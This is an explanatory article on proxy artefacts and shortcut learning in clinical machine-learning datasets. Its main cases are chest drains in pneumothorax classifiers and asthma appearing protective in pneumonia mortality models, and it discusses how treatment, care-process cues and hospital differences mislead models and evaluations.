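# Proxy Artefacts in Clinical and Other Machine-Learning Datasets: How Common They Are and Why They Are Hard to Foresee

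## What a proxy artefact is, and what it is not

In machine learning, a proxy artefact is an association between a feature of the data and the correct answer that is real in the dataset but does not hold, or misleads, in the model's intended use. Hospital records, X-ray archives, photographs and collections of exam questions all contain such associations. Asthma can look protective in the records of pneumonia patients because hospitals treat asthmatic patients so intensively, and the make of a scanner can correlate with a disease because the hospital that uses it sees sicker people. A model that relies on such an association is following a shortcut, and may score well in every test its developers run but fail on the patients they built it for.

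### Learning from labelled examples

Proxy artefacts arise mostly in supervised learning, in which developers give a model many examples together with the right answers. Each example has features, such as a patient's age, a blood value or the pixels of an X-ray, and a label, which is the answer to predict, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers only to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The model receives pictures and labels but no account of what makes a bird a waterbird, so it may match the labels just as well by using the water behind the bird as by using the bird's feet.

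Developers usually split their data three ways, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They train the model on one part, use a second to help choose its settings, and hold back a third, the test set, until the end to estimate how the model will perform on new cases.

Models that predict a yes-or-no label are commonly measured by their AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1.0, guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy patients above diseased ones.

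Most of the data are observational. They record events as they happened, including doctors' decisions about whom to scan, on which machine and how urgently. In an experiment, by contrast, a researcher assigns treatments at random, so that the treatment does not depend on anything else about the patient. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe observational data as a static snapshot. Nobody can change one variable in it and see whether another changes.

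A dataset also goes out of date. The distribution of cases, meaning how common each feature and label is and how they occur together, changes when a model moves to another hospital, and it can change even within the same hospital. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) points out that patient populations and clinical practice change over time, and that introducing a predictive model can itself alter the practice that produced its training data.

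### One cue, two tasks

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube, also called a chest drain, to let the air out. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) explain in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that popular collections of chest X-rays include many images taken after this treatment, so the tube and the label "pneumothorax" often appear together. The association is real, since patients with chest tubes do tend to have collapsed lungs.

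When a model's task is to find chest tubes, the tube is the target rather than a proxy. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with two targets, the collapsed lung and the tube. Under the labelling instructions in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), a tube counts as misplaced if the radiology report mentions a sizeable or worsening pneumothorax on the same side, so the disease is evidence about the tube rather than the reverse.

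Now suppose the task is to diagnose a collapsed lung in an emergency department, where the patients who need the diagnosis do not yet have a chest drain. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) measured how much a network's performance drops when the drain is absent. They trained the network on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and tested it on 300 diseased and 300 healthy images. The AUC was 0.85 when all the diseased images showed a drain and 0.77 when none did. The gap was wider on a second public collection that was not used for training, 0.81 against 0.66.

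In one recent project, chest drains were the target of one model and a proxy artefact for another. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians directed an AI coding agent to build diagnostic models. One clinician warned that chest drains might mislead a pneumothorax model. The training images were not labelled for drains, so the agent first built a drain detector, which found every drain in its test set and was right on 97.1% of the images. The agent then used the detector's output to train the pneumothorax model to rely less on drains. The partial correlation between the pneumothorax model's output and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07, and the AUC on drain-free images rose in all five test collections, in one of them from 0.701 to 0.898.

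Whether a feature is a proxy artefact depends on the model's intended use as well as its label. A hospital searching last year's archive for everyone who had a collapsed lung could sensibly let a model use the drains, since they point to the right patients, even though the label is the same one the emergency department uses. Zhao and colleagues accept that their finished model works less well outside its validated uses. Its usage notes exclude patients who already have a drain from those uses, and give its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it catches) as 55% for them, against 68% on drain-free images.

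Deciding what counts as a proxy artefact is a matter of taste only in the choice of use. Once a developer has named the use, whether the association holds there is a question of fact, which can be answered with evidence such as the AUCs with and without drains. Bell and Wang come close to treating the whole question as a matter of taste when they write that spuriousness "is in the eye of the beholder".

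### Two hospitals, with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how well a model can predict disease from a proxy artefact alone. Hospital A supplies 1,000 images, 300 of them from diseased patients, and Hospital B supplies another 1,000, 20 of them from diseased patients. The model cannot detect disease in the lungs, but it can tell the hospitals apart, perhaps from a mark in the corner of the film. The best it can do is score each image with its hospital's disease rate, which is 0.30 for A and 0.02 for B.

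The pool has 320 diseased and 1,680 healthy patients, so there are 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. These pairs fall into four groups.

| Diseased patient from | Healthy patient from | Number of pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 300 × 980 = 294,000 | diseased patient |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | tie |
| B | B | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | tie |
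| B | A | 20 × 700 = 14,000 | healthy patient |

The AUC is the number of correctly ordered pairs plus half the ties, divided by the total number of pairs: (294,000 + 229,600 / 2) / 537,600 = 408,800 / 537,600, or 0.76. Many readers would take that as a sign of moderate skill. Within either hospital, however, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50. The model gives every patient at hospital A a score of 0.30, so it can't help a doctor there tell which of today's patients are ill.

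Now suppose the disease rates at A and B swap, perhaps because A has closed its specialist ward and B has opened one. The model is unchanged and still scores A's images higher. It now ranks only 20 × 700 = 14,000 pairs correctly and 294,000 incorrectly, with the same number of ties as before. The AUC is (14,000 + 114,800) / 537,600, or about 0.24, which is worse than chance.

Real networks can behave much like this. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on chest X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs mostly occurred together. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where every diseased patient had a drain and no healthy patient did, and 0.23 on images with the opposite arrangement. (A model that used only the drain would have scored 1 and 0.) Their explanation, which also fits the invented case, is that ordinary training fits a model's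 scores to the disease rate of each group it can recognise. When they adjusted the scores afterwards to a common disease rate for images with and without drains, the AUC was 0.73 on both test sets, so the network had also learned something about lungs. The same adjustment to the two-hospital model would leave an AUC of 0.50, because that model has learned nothing else about the disease.

A held-out test set, the usual safeguard, would not have caught the fault. Suppose the developers of the two-hospital model set aside a random fifth of the pool. They can expect about 200 images from A, with 60 diseased patients, and 200 from B, with 4. Every count of pairs in the table shrinks by a factor of 25, but the proportions stay the same, so the AUC is again 0.76. A test set ten times as large would estimate the AUC more precisely but would still not reveal the fault. Random splitting gives the test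 set the same mixture of hospitals and the same gap in disease rates as the training set, so the shortcut works equally well in both. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, list this among the reasons shortcuts go unnoticed.

A held-out set measures whether a pattern persists in further cases from the same source, and a proxy artefact does persist in them. To expose it, the developers would have to compute the AUC separately within each hospital (a stratified test) or test the model on cases from a hospital that supplied none of its training data (external validation). For a real pair of hospital systems, Zech and colleagues found an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems.

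### Neighbouring faults, and a proxy that is no fault

Chance also produces correlations. Bell and Wang give the example of a sample in which the phase of the moon happens to correlate with air pollution, though the correlation disappears in a new sample. A model that fits chance correlations overfits, meaning it does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. Test sets are good at detecting this. The two-hospital model does not overfit in this sense, since it does equally well on new images from the same pool.

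A confounder influences both a feature and the label, which makes them move together. Many proxy artefacts arise this way, but not all. The chest drain involves no confounder, because the disease leads to the drain directly. Confounding also doesn't always produce an artefact. Bell and Wang note that the moon's phase governs both the tides and the brightness of the night. Night-time light has no effect on the sea, yet a model that predicted the tide from it might do reasonably well. The light is a useful proxy because its link to the tide holds where people mean to use it. Medicine depends on such proxies, and so does nearly every prediction from indirect signs. The proxy would become an artefact if someone moved the light meter under a street lamp, because the readings would no longer depend mainly on the moon.

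The boundary between proxy artefacts and data leakage is less clear. In the narrow sense, leakage means that a model receives information it could not have in honest use, as when copies of the same image are in both the training and test sets. Careful data handling prevents this. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use the word more broadly. Their eight types include features that give the answer away, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure, and test sets drawn from a different population than the one a study makes claims about. Many proxy artefacts would count as leakage of this last type, which is where Kapoor and Narayanan place the findings of Zech and colleagues. There is still a reason to keep the terms apart, because the fault remains even when the training and test sets are completely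 separate and the mark in the corner of the film is present on every new image.

With a label proxy, the problem is the target the model is trained to predict. A health system that wants to find its sickest patients may train a model to predict their costs, because it has records of costs but not of illness. Such a model could use only sensible features and predict costs very well in every hospital, yet still miss sick people who had received little care. Removing a suspicious feature does not help, because the model is still trained to predict costs instead of illness.

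### The names in the literature

Researchers have studied these problems under several names, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues complain that the variety makes related work hard to find. Steinmann and colleagues tried to organise the terms. They define a task as a mapping from input features to a target, and identify which features are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A *spurious correlation* is any correlation between the target and a feature that is not relevant in this sense. It depends on both the data and the task, and it exists whether or not anyone trains a model. If the task were to classify habitats instead of birds, for example, the water would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. A *shortcut* appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

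Steinmann and colleagues use *Clever Hans behaviour* to mean using a shortcut. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression, and that it could not answer when it could not see a human face. The term *confounder* causes the most confusion, because some machine-learning papers use it for the shortcut feature itself, such as the water behind a bird in a photo. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the term for its causal meaning, a common cause of feature and label.

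They also separate spurious correlations by origin. Some are world-induced, such as the one between waterbirds and water, which even an ideal sample of photographs would show because waterbirds spend more time near water. Others are sampling-induced, as when all the waterbird pictures come from a photographer who signs the prints. The chest drain correlation is largely world-induced, because doctors put drains in patients with collapsed lungs. More careful collection can remove sampling-induced correlations, but it cannot by itself remove world-induced ones.

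Researchers define spurious correlations differently. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye and colleagues (2024) define one as a correlation between a class label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious feature can predict the label perfectly in the data at hand. The two-hospital case supports their objection, because the hospital is the only thing in it that predicts the label. Statisticians traditionally call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but when Bell and Wang classified 287 machine-learning papers by how they explained what was wrong with such correlations, only 12 used a causal account. The most common explanation, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it was harmful (80) and that a human would not use it (53).

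The term proxy artefact follows the 126 in judging a correlation by whether it generalises. If some detail of the background predicted the bird correctly everywhere the model would be used, it would not be a proxy artefact, though Steinmann and colleagues could still call the correlation spurious because it is not the intended way to tell birds apart. Bell and Wang observe that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely say which new data they have in mind, and no correlation holds in every conceivable setting. Anyone who calls an association a proxy artefact therefore has to say for which patients, at which hospitals and at what point in their care the model is supposed to work.

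## Treatment that makes high-risk patients look safe

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University set out to build a model to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely go home. Some patients need a hospital bed, while others would recover at home on antibiotic tablets, more comfortably and at a much lower cost. The group's records covered only patients admitted to hospital, and in those records patients with asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia than patients without it.

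### The pneumonia project

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods for predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die in hospital. The methods included logistic regression (a standard statistical method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results), a neural network, and a program that learns if-then rules. The records covered 14,199 adults at 78 American hospitals from July 1987 to December 1988. Clinicians picked 46 features that might be related to survival, including age, blood tests, X-ray findings and a history of asthma.

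That label does not quite match the decision. To use it, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient who is very unlikely to die under hospital treatment is also very unlikely to die at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), which describes the rule learner, and planned to check their model against data that included outpatients. A trial that sent patients home at random would have tested the assumption directly, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out as unethical because it would have sent home some severely ill people whom doctors would have admitted.

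Neither paper mentions that the assumption looked wrong for asthma. Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project, reported that the rule learner had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than the general population. The rule described the records correctly, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that produced those good results.

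The group decided not to try its neural networks on patients, although they were its most accurate models. Nobody could read what a network had learned, but if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely found it too. The group could have dealt with that pattern by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, relabelling them all as having died, or removing the asthma feature, but it worried about patterns it didn't know about. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The group went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the asthma weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

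How much accuracy this caution sacrificed depends on the dataset. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural networks and 0.77 for logistic regression on one of the project's datasets, but a gap of only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. Cooper and colleagues had found that the error rates of all eight models on those patients were within one percentage point of each other, mostly too close to separate without a far larger test set. The wider gap probably comes from a smaller, later dataset, on which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, also found that a neural network predicted best.

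### How good care reverses a risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die without intensive treatment and 8% die with it, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die under ordinary hospital care. Doctors treat every asthmatic intensively, so the records for 1,000 asthmatics and 9,000 other patients contain 80 and 990 deaths respectively. A model that fits these records well predicts a risk of 8% for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else, so it ranks asthmatics as safer to send home. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, all 1,000 asthmatics go home without intensive treatment, and 200 of them die instead of 80.

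More data would not correct the model, because 8% is the true death rate of asthmatics who receive intensive treatment. A held-out test set would confirm the figure, and so would external validation if doctors at the new hospital also treat asthmatics intensively. The pattern appeared in the pneumonia records even though they came from 78 hospitals. This makes a treatment-effect artefact harder to catch than a shortcut based on the hospital or the scanner, which tends to fail when the model is used at a new site.

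The size of the distortion depends on how many of the high-risk patients receive the treatment. If doctors treat a share *q* of asthmatics intensively, and choose them without regard to how ill they are, then

recorded risk = *q* × 8% + (1 − *q*) × 20%.

With *q* at 0.9, the recorded risk is 9.2%, and asthma still looks protective. At 0.75 it is 11%, the same as for everyone else, so a model would show no effect of asthma. At 0.5 it is 14%, and asthma looks dangerous, as a doctor would expect. Nobody reviewing the model would see anything odd, even though it would understate the untreated risk by six percentage points. The rule learner's result stood out only because it showed asthma lowering the risk instead of raising it.

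Deleting the asthma feature doesn't help much. In the invented records, the model would then give every patient the pooled rate of 10.7%, which is about half the asthmatics' untreated risk. Other features, such as wheezing (one of the 46), can also carry some of the same information. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says that removing such variables cannot solve the problem.

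### A model that people can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a kind of glass-box model, one whose learned effects a person can plot and change. Its full name is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, and its formula is

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here E[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, *p*, and g converts it to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which serve as the patient's score. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and shows how much that feature adds to or subtracts from the score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and is plotted as a heat map. Plain logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2, and a feature that adds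 one point raises the risk to about 23%.

Caruana and colleagues first fitted the single-feature curves with many small decision trees. They then ranked all 1,035 pairs of features by how well each accounted for the remaining errors, and kept ten. They repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much each curve varied.

The training set and the 4,352-patient test set were the same as in the 1990s. Across both sets, 1,542 patients (10.86%) had died. The model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and 0.854 for the additive model without pairs. These differences are small, but they show that a readable model need not be less accurate on this dataset.

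The asthma term was negative again, and so were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s project had not noticed. According to Caruana, the old rule learner never produced a rule about chest pain, and the neural network had probably learned the pattern without anyone knowing. If so, the group had been right to worry about other hidden patterns in the network. Caruana and colleagues only "suspect" that patients with lung disease or chest pain get earlier and more aggressive care, and they want further investigation before anyone edits those terms. They also warn that the curves show correlations, and that a curve can change shape when someone adds or removes another feature and retrains the model.

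The model is easy to edit because its score is a sum of terms, each averaging zero over the training patients. A person can delete the asthma term without changing the average score, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to keep suspect features in the model during training, let it become as biased as it can, and only then delete or change the terms. The suspect effect is then more likely to collect in one visible term than to spread across wheezing, blood oxygen and other features associated with asthma.

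The editor still has to choose a number, and the records may not contain it. In the invented example, asthma lowers the log odds of death by 0.35 compared with other patients. Setting that difference to zero gives asthmatics the same 11% risk as everyone else. To match their untreated risk of 20%, the editor would have to set it to +0.70. That value can't be estimated from the records, because every asthmatic in them received intensive treatment, so it has to come from medical judgement or other data.

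### Jumps and reversals at treatment thresholds

Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so effective treatment leaves just one term with the wrong sign. A measurement such as a blood value has a curve, and treatment can leave a recognisable shape in it. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports a systematic search for such shapes.

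In a newer version of the additive model, fitted to the same pneumonia records, the odds of death (deaths divided by survivals) were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease, after adjustment for the other features. These patterns did not depend on the type of model, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm.

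Risk changed abruptly or reversed direction with several measurements. Creatinine and urea nitrogen are waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so risk should rise steadily with both. Instead, risk rose steeply as urea nitrogen went from 30 to 40 milligrams per decilitre, then stayed flat up to 80. The step was sharper for men than for women, which Lengerich and colleagues take as a sign that doctors applied the threshold more strictly to men. Creatinine above 5 milligrams per decilitre, which indicates advanced kidney trouble, was associated with better survival. Risk also jumped as systolic blood pressure fell below 80.

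To see whether treatment could produce such shapes, Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases, combining four possible treatment effects with two ways doctors might use the treatment. The treatment could flatten the risk curve, cap risk, lower the measurement itself, or give a constant benefit. Doctors either followed a threshold strictly or used it as loose guidance. The arithmetic is the same as in the asthma example, except that the treated share *q* now depends on the measurement. Under a strict rule, *q* jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. If the threshold is too high, risk keeps rising among untreated patients just below it, then drops suddenly where treatment begins. Under loose guidance, *q* rises gradually, and the sudden drop becomes a hump, with the highest risk in the middle of the range. The simulations show that treatment alone can create jumps and reversals, though other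 causes could too.

Lengerich and colleagues then wrote two statistical tests to find these shapes automatically. The test for jumps takes the fitted curve *f* and makes a second version, *f̃*, in which a straight line replaces the step at one threshold. It then compares how probable the recorded deaths and survivals are under each:

T = log P(*Y* | *X*, *f*) − log P(*Y* | *X*, *f̃*).

A large positive value means the data fit a real step better than a smooth slope. The test for reversals computes the slope of the curve between neighbouring points and finds where the slope changes sign. It counts only peaks, because valleys are usually expected, since most blood values have a healthy middle range with danger on both sides. Resampling the patients shows how far chance could explain either result.

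They applied the model to three versions of MIMIC, a public collection of about three decades of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays.

| Feature | Pattern in the risk of death | What changed from the oldest version to the newest |
|---|---|---|
| Urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then a plateau | Faded |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | The jumps at 50 to 60 smoothed out; the one at 80 persisted |
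| Sodium | Risk falls again above 150 mEq/L | Persisted in all three versions |
| Creatinine | Risk peaks at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | Grew between the second version and the third |

The healthy range for sodium is 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre, yet patients above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145. A model that used this pattern to set priorities could move treatment away from the people with the most dangerous sodium levels. The creatinine result suggests that such artefacts need not disappear as medicine improves. Better treatment for the sickest patients enlarges the artefact by lowering their recorded risk further below their untreated risk.

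### Is treatment the right explanation?

Lengerich and colleagues infer the effect of treatment mainly from the shape of the risk curves. Treatment was not randomised, and a hump in a curve does not show what caused it. They accept that firm causal conclusions will need prospective studies, and that some apparent jumps may appear because there are few patients in those ranges.

Their best answer to this objection comes from treatment records in the newest version of MIMIC. Around a sodium level of 150, where risk begins to fall, doctors gave more water and electrolyte replacement. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for very sick patients, rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. These records measure the share *q* directly, and it changes about where the theory predicts. They support treatment as the explanation for sodium and creatinine much better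 than the curves alone could, but they don't show that the treatment saved the patients. Someone on long-term dialysis, for example, can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, so patients at the far end of the curve may differ from those in the middle in ways other than treatment.

There is no such evidence for asthma. None of the 46 features in the pneumonia data records admission to intensive care, and Lengerich and colleagues' treatment records come from a different dataset and concern different conditions. Caruana and colleagues state the intensive-care explanation as a fact, but Caruana's 2017 account is more tentative. When the team brought the rule to a project meeting, the doctors thought it over and said that the pattern was "probably" real and that most asthmatics had "probably" gone straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care. They added that people with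 asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Both explanations are informed guesses by people who knew the practice of the time.

Asthma has been linked to lower mortality in recent Spanish data as well as in American hospitals in the 1980s. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that asthma was associated with 22% lower odds of death, and with 27% lower odds among patients in hospital. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* found lower hospital mortality among women who had asthma as well as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and suggested selection or milder illness on admission as possible reasons.

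Intensive care alone does not easily explain the lower death rate among patients with stable asthma in a study where every patient was already critically ill. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over 28 days, those with stable asthma died at about two-thirds the rate of those without asthma (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97). Patients having an asthma attack had four times the odds of dying in intensive care compared with non-asthmatics, although that estimate is very imprecise. Doctors may have admitted stable asthmatics to intensive care at an earlier stage of illness, which would favour early care over intensive care as the explanation.

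Evidence from influenza points the other way. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* discusses the finding by Myles and colleagues that asthmatic patients were as likely as others to have pneumonia on admission and more likely to have severe breathing trouble, so they had not come in with milder disease. Myles and colleagues thought that steroids taken before admission contributed to the better outcomes, but the benefit appeared only in asthmatics. The paper itself favours a biological explanation, as its title indicates, in which allergic airway disease gives some protection against combined infection with influenza and a common pneumonia bacterium.

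Inhaled steroids, which many asthmatics use every day, are a related candidate. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* followed 473 pneumonia patients with asthma, chronic bronchitis or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Those on inhaled steroids were about twice as likely to enter hospital. The study found no significant link between inhaled steroids and death within 30 days, but with only ten deaths, it could easily have missed a link.

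The coding of the pneumonia data may also partly explain why asthma looks protective. One of the 46 features counts how many of ten chronic conditions, including asthma, a patient has. Suppose the count adds 0.2 to the risk score for each condition, but asthma really adds only 0.05. An additive model can then fit the data by giving asthma its own term of −0.15, which looks protective although asthma is slightly harmful. This could account for part of the 20% reduction in odds for asthma, and part of the 18% reduction for chronic lung disease, which is also in the count. Coding can't be the whole explanation, since other datasets contain the same association. The chest-pain feature is named differently in two papers. Cooper and colleagues listed it in 1997 as "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that often comes with the pneumonia itself, whereas the 2015 paper calls it "history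 of chest pain". If the older name is right, the feature is weak evidence of whether the patient was already under a doctor's care.

These explanations have different consequences for deciding whether to send a patient home. An asthmatic who goes home loses intensive care but keeps the inhaler, any natural protection, and the advantage of having come in early. If intensive care explains the low death rate, the association would not hold at home and is a proxy artefact. If early arrival or steroids explain it, some of the association would hold at home, and the model would be partly right. The published evidence does not establish how much each explanation contributes. Since doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, and a mistake would lead to deaths, the 1990s group had good reason to act as if intensive care explained most of the low death rate.

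### Risk under usual care and risk without treatment

The rule sounds paradoxical because "risk" can mean either of two quantities, which *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. Risk under current care is the chance of a bad outcome if doctors keep treating such patients as they did in the records. A potential risk is the chance of that outcome if the patient were treated in a particular way, or went without that treatment. In the invented example, the asthmatics' risk under current care is 8%, and their potential risk without intensive treatment is 20%. Both figures are correct, but a model trained on the records estimates only the first.

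The risk estimate a user needs depends on whether the prediction will change treatment. Caruana gives the example of a health insurer that wants to forecast deaths to set prices and reserves. The insurer's forecast doesn't change how asthmatics are treated, so its model should score them as low-risk, and editing the asthma term would make the model worse. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk patients would face at home.

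Adding treatment to the model as a feature and setting it to "no" can fail to predict a patient's risk without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues show why, using a model of heart disease and stroke from New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15%. Switching the medication to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%, even though the drug is not harming her. People who take it tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but is not included in the model. Training only on people who don't take the drug also gives about 11%, because those people are healthier to begin with. Likewise, in the pneumonia project, a column for intensive care would have separated patients whom doctors judged to be in danger from patients whom they did not.

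A model that ignores treatment, as the pneumonia models did, estimates patients' risk under current care. Van Geloven and colleagues find the same weakness in QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins. Its developers did not account for people who began taking statins during follow-up. A person may therefore get a low score partly because similar people later took statins.

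Their remedy is to name the treatment decision first and then estimate the risk under each option. With observational data, this requires a record of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, as well as comparable patients who received each option. Randomised trials avoid the first requirement, but they are often small and cover a narrow range of patients. The pneumonia researchers partly addressed the problem in the 2005 dataset, which included people treated at home and counted severe complications and some emergency admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes, along with death. Under such a label, a patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care no longer looks low-risk. But doctors still chose who went home, so the comparison between home and hospital could still be confounded in the same way as the blood-pressure example.

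A hospital also cannot rely on accuracy checks after it starts using a model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, where a hospital that used to treat everyone, or no one, starts using a model to decide which of the two groups to treat. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a high predicted risk, and this does harm, the AUC falls. This happens in the invented pneumonia case. While all patients are in hospital, a model that ranks asthmatics as safer has an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing because asthma is its only feature. Once the asthmatics go home and 20% of them die, the AUC drops to 0.46, so monitoring would detect the problem only after the extra deaths.

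In other settings, a model can cause harm without any drop in its measured performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a cancer centre that decides to reserve radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it best. They now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours and so raises the model's AUC.

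Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual death rates. If a model in their setting is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, the hospital has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model that was well calibrated before deployment will therefore be miscalibrated for some patients afterwards. These proofs assume a single two-valued feature and a uniform earlier treatment policy, which real hospitals do not have, but one counterexample is enough to show that a high AUC after deployment does not prove a model is safe.

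They recommend instead giving the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, and comparing how the two groups' patients fare. Cooper and colleagues proposed a very similar trial for the pneumonia models in 1997. For a model to pass, doctors with access to it would have to send more patients home than doctors without it, and their patients would have to do at least as well.

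## Clinicians' decisions as cues, and labels that stand in for health

A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A model trained on hospital records can therefore learn, without ever seeing a test result, that a heart attack is more likely when a doctor has ordered a troponin test. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* to explain how a model can make impressive predictions yet add little to what doctors already know.

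The troponin order is a care-process cue, meaning that it predicts the label because it reflects what clinicians did or suspected. Unlike a treatment-effect artefact, which makes dangerous conditions look safe, a care-process cue usually predicts risk in the right direction. It misleads because it enters the record only after a clinician has become worried, so a developer can credit the model with detecting a problem that the clinician already suspected. Care also shapes the labels, because diagnoses, treatments and bills depend on who received care as well as on who was ill.

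### The hour of a blood test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared laboratory test results with the presence and timing of the test orders. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. The outcome was whether a patient was alive three years after that year ended.

In the first experiment, a model used only a patient's age, sex and race and whether the record contained a particular test. The presence of the test helped predict survival for 233 of 272 common tests (86%), after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Having the test was linked to a higher risk of death for 211 of these tests and a lower risk for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests, because doctors tend to order those 22 at routine check-ups.

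The second experiment compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour and day of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 36 of the 210 tests, neither the result nor the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 (68%) of the other 174.

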